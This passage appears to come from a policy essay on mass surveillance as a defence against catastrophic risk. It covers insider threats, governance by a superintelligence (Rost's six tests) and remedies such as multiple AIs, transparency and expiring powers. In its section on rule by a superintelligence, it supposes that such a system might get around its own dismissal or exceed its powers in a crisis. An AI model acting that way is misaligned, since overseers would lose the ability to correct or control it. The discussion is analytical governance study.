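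The philosopher Michael Huemer is sympathetic to libertarianism, and until recently he knew of no very strong argument against it. In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) sets out one that he finds hard to answer. Like Bostrom, he fears that technology will eventually let one person destroy everything at little cost, and that somebody will want to. He thinks targeted restrictions and defensive technologies may fail because nobody can anticipate every threat, which leaves close monitoring of everybody at all times. He dislikes this answer and ends by asking his readers for a better one.

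Huemer doesn't cite Bostrom, but he adds the important point that the monitoring should apply "especially" to government officials. One reader replied that the state has historically been the best tool for a small group that wants to ruin a whole people. Huemer agreed, but answered that we still have to work out what to do about crazy individuals, and that we need a solution to all the dangers at once. He is right that the two dangers don't cancel out, but a stronger state reduces the danger from individuals while increasing the danger from government.

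This is also the trouble with Bostrom's suggestion to build the monitoring system early and leave most of it switched off. A would-be dictator today has to spend years recruiting informers and installing equipment, which gives opponents time to notice, but with a finished system on standby he would only have to give an order. If a new government takes office every five years, and each has a three per cent chance of turning the system against its opponents, the chance that at least one does so over a century is 46 per cent.

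### The angry official

A regime large enough to watch the world would employ some of the people it was looking for, though this report has so far treated the malicious individual as an outsider. If monitoring took about nine million officers, as estimated earlier, and one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, about nine of the officers would belong to it. Even if screening kept out nine in ten such people, there would be a 59 per cent chance that at least one got through. Officers would also have to be replaced, and if they served for ten years on average, about nine such people would get past the screening over a century.

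Such people would be far more dangerous than an ordinary citizen with the same grievance. They would know which alarms the software ignores and when inspections take place. Some would have authorised access to a superintelligence. Others could find methods of attack in the system's library of threats, since software can recognise preparations for an attack only if someone has described them to it. In the "easy nukes" story, careless or disgruntled employees of the government laboratories are among those who leak the secret.

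The 2001 anthrax attacks were probably a real case of this kind. Someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people and infecting 17 others. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, a programme meant to protect the country from biological attack gave a troubled employee the skill and materials to carry one out.

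The malicious person could also be the person in charge. In March 1945, with the war lost, Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's remaining industry, bridges and railways. Officials, including his armaments minister Albert Speer, obstructed the order, and little of it was carried out. An obedient superintelligence in charge of the same infrastructure would have carried it out.

### Rule by a superintelligence

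A regime could reduce the number of possible traitors by replacing some of its human staff with a superintelligence. It would then need to explain why anyone should accept the machine's authority and how people could correct the machine.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines a cautious version of this arrangement. A superintelligence gets one limited job, such as watching for threats to human survival, and national and local governments keep all their other powers. Human institutions can override or dismiss the system, and must renew its mandate at regular intervals. Rost also assumes that the system tries to do its job, so the problems below don't come from a machine pursuing its own aims.

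Rost then applies six tests to it and sorts the failures by what it would take to fix them.

| Test | What it asks | What a solution would need |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess the reasons for its decisions? | New political theory |
| Accountability | Can people make it explain itself and penalise failure? | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Technical progress, though this is disputed |
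| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Can society carry on if it fails? | Better institutions |

The argument rests on what Rost calls cognitive comparability, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Political theorists have never had to state this assumption because it has always been true. For example, a legislature can supervise a central bank even though the bankers know more about money. Legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and replace them. These checks can fail separately, so if the bank is secretive, legislators can still question and replace the governor.

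Rost argues that the checks would fail together with a superintelligence, because each depends on people being able to judge the system's performance for themselves. Better tools might let people see inside the system, but that helps only if they can understand what they see. Dismissing the system works only if it cannot get around the dismissal.

Its limited job might also expand, since few serious problems fall within one area of policy. Legislatures might give it more and more tasks because it performs so well, and each transfer would be democratic. In a crisis, it might exceed its powers, succeed and receive approval afterwards.

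Rost finds the most promising defence in the work of the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People need not understand the authority's reasoning as long as they can check its record. This test is sensible for most tasks but works badly for preventing rare catastrophes, because a system with an unacceptable failure rate could easily go a century without a visible mistake.

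People could still check many of the system's individual decisions. Finding a plotter among eight billion people may take superhuman intelligence, but an ordinary police officer can open a suspect's garage and see whether there is a weapon inside. Rost's problem is most serious when the system calls for action before there is any physical evidence, or when it proposes a new rule for reasons that nobody can follow. A government could limit the damage by letting the system direct searches and leaving every arrest to humans who have seen physical evidence, but it would then respond more slowly and miss some attacks.

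Enhancement might also narrow the gap in understanding. Citizens with their own superintelligences could ask them to examine the ruling one, though this would help only if their systems were independent of it. Members of a transhuman collective might follow at least part of the ruling system's reasoning directly. Unenhanced people would still have to trust what others told them.

### Remedies against abuse

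Rost suggests having several superintelligences with different objectives check one another, and Peterson and colleagues also prefer many AI systems serving different owners to a single ruler. Dividing authority among machines or human bodies has a drawback that depends on how many of them must agree. Suppose five bodies jointly control the monitoring system, each has an independent one per cent chance per year of capture by a hostile group, and the others restore any captured body at the end of the year.

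| Bodies that must agree to an action | Yearly chance that captured bodies can abuse the system | Yearly chance that captured bodies can block it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |

A unanimity rule almost eliminates tyranny but lets one captured body shut down everyone's protection. A majority rule protects well against both dangers, but only because captured bodies are repaired every year. If they stayed captured, the chance that a hostile group controlled at least three of them after a century would be 74 per cent. The table also assumes that each body is captured separately, but one political movement, or one very persuasive superintelligence, might win over all five.

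Mutual transparency would let citizens watch the officials who watch them. Peterson and colleagues take the idea from David Brin's book *The Transparent Society*. They think it could curb abuses but would destroy privacy. It would probably work well against an officer who spied on a neighbour, but less well against a government that no longer cares what people see. It would also show plotters where the police were.

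Peterson and colleagues prefer a network of automatic monitors that reveal nothing to humans unless a person meets criteria that everyone agreed on in advance. William Binney, then a senior official at the US National Security Agency, tried a similar system called ThinThread. It filtered communications and encrypted any data about individuals. Analysts could read that data only if a judge found probable cause to connect the person with a serious crime. The agency cancelled ThinThread shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked these protections.

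ThinThread's privacy protections seem to have been technically feasible but dependent on the agency's willingness to keep them. A worldwide version would have to make them much harder to remove, which requires software that neither attackers nor its own operators can alter. Peterson and colleagues' best example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a mathematical proof of its security and withstood a simulated attack that no other software had survived. But the proof assumes that the hardware behaves as its designers described. Someone must also be able to update the criteria as new weapons appear, and could abuse that power.

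Powers that expire are the oldest of these remedies. In an emergency, the Roman Republic could appoint a dictator, who had full authority for at most six months and had to preserve the existing constitution. Rost gives the example of Cincinnatus, who took the office in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in 16 days and resigned. The arrangement relied on a dictator who was not much more capable than his peers and who cared what they thought of him. Four centuries later, Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Modern emergency powers have also tended to outlast their emergencies. Rost cites the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, who found that the procedures for ending such powers are weaker than those for granting them.

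Expiry dates are poorly suited to laws against a permanent danger. If the monitoring law needs renewal every five years and each renewal has a 98 per cent chance of passing, the law has only a 67 per cent chance of surviving a century. Legislators who understood this might renew it without debate, in which case the expiry date would not protect anyone. They could reduce the problem by letting different powers lapse in different years, so that one lost vote would not remove all protection. They could also tie each power to the specific weakness that justified it. For instance, a law that allowed close monitoring of private laboratories could end once most buildings had air filters good enough to stop an outbreak.
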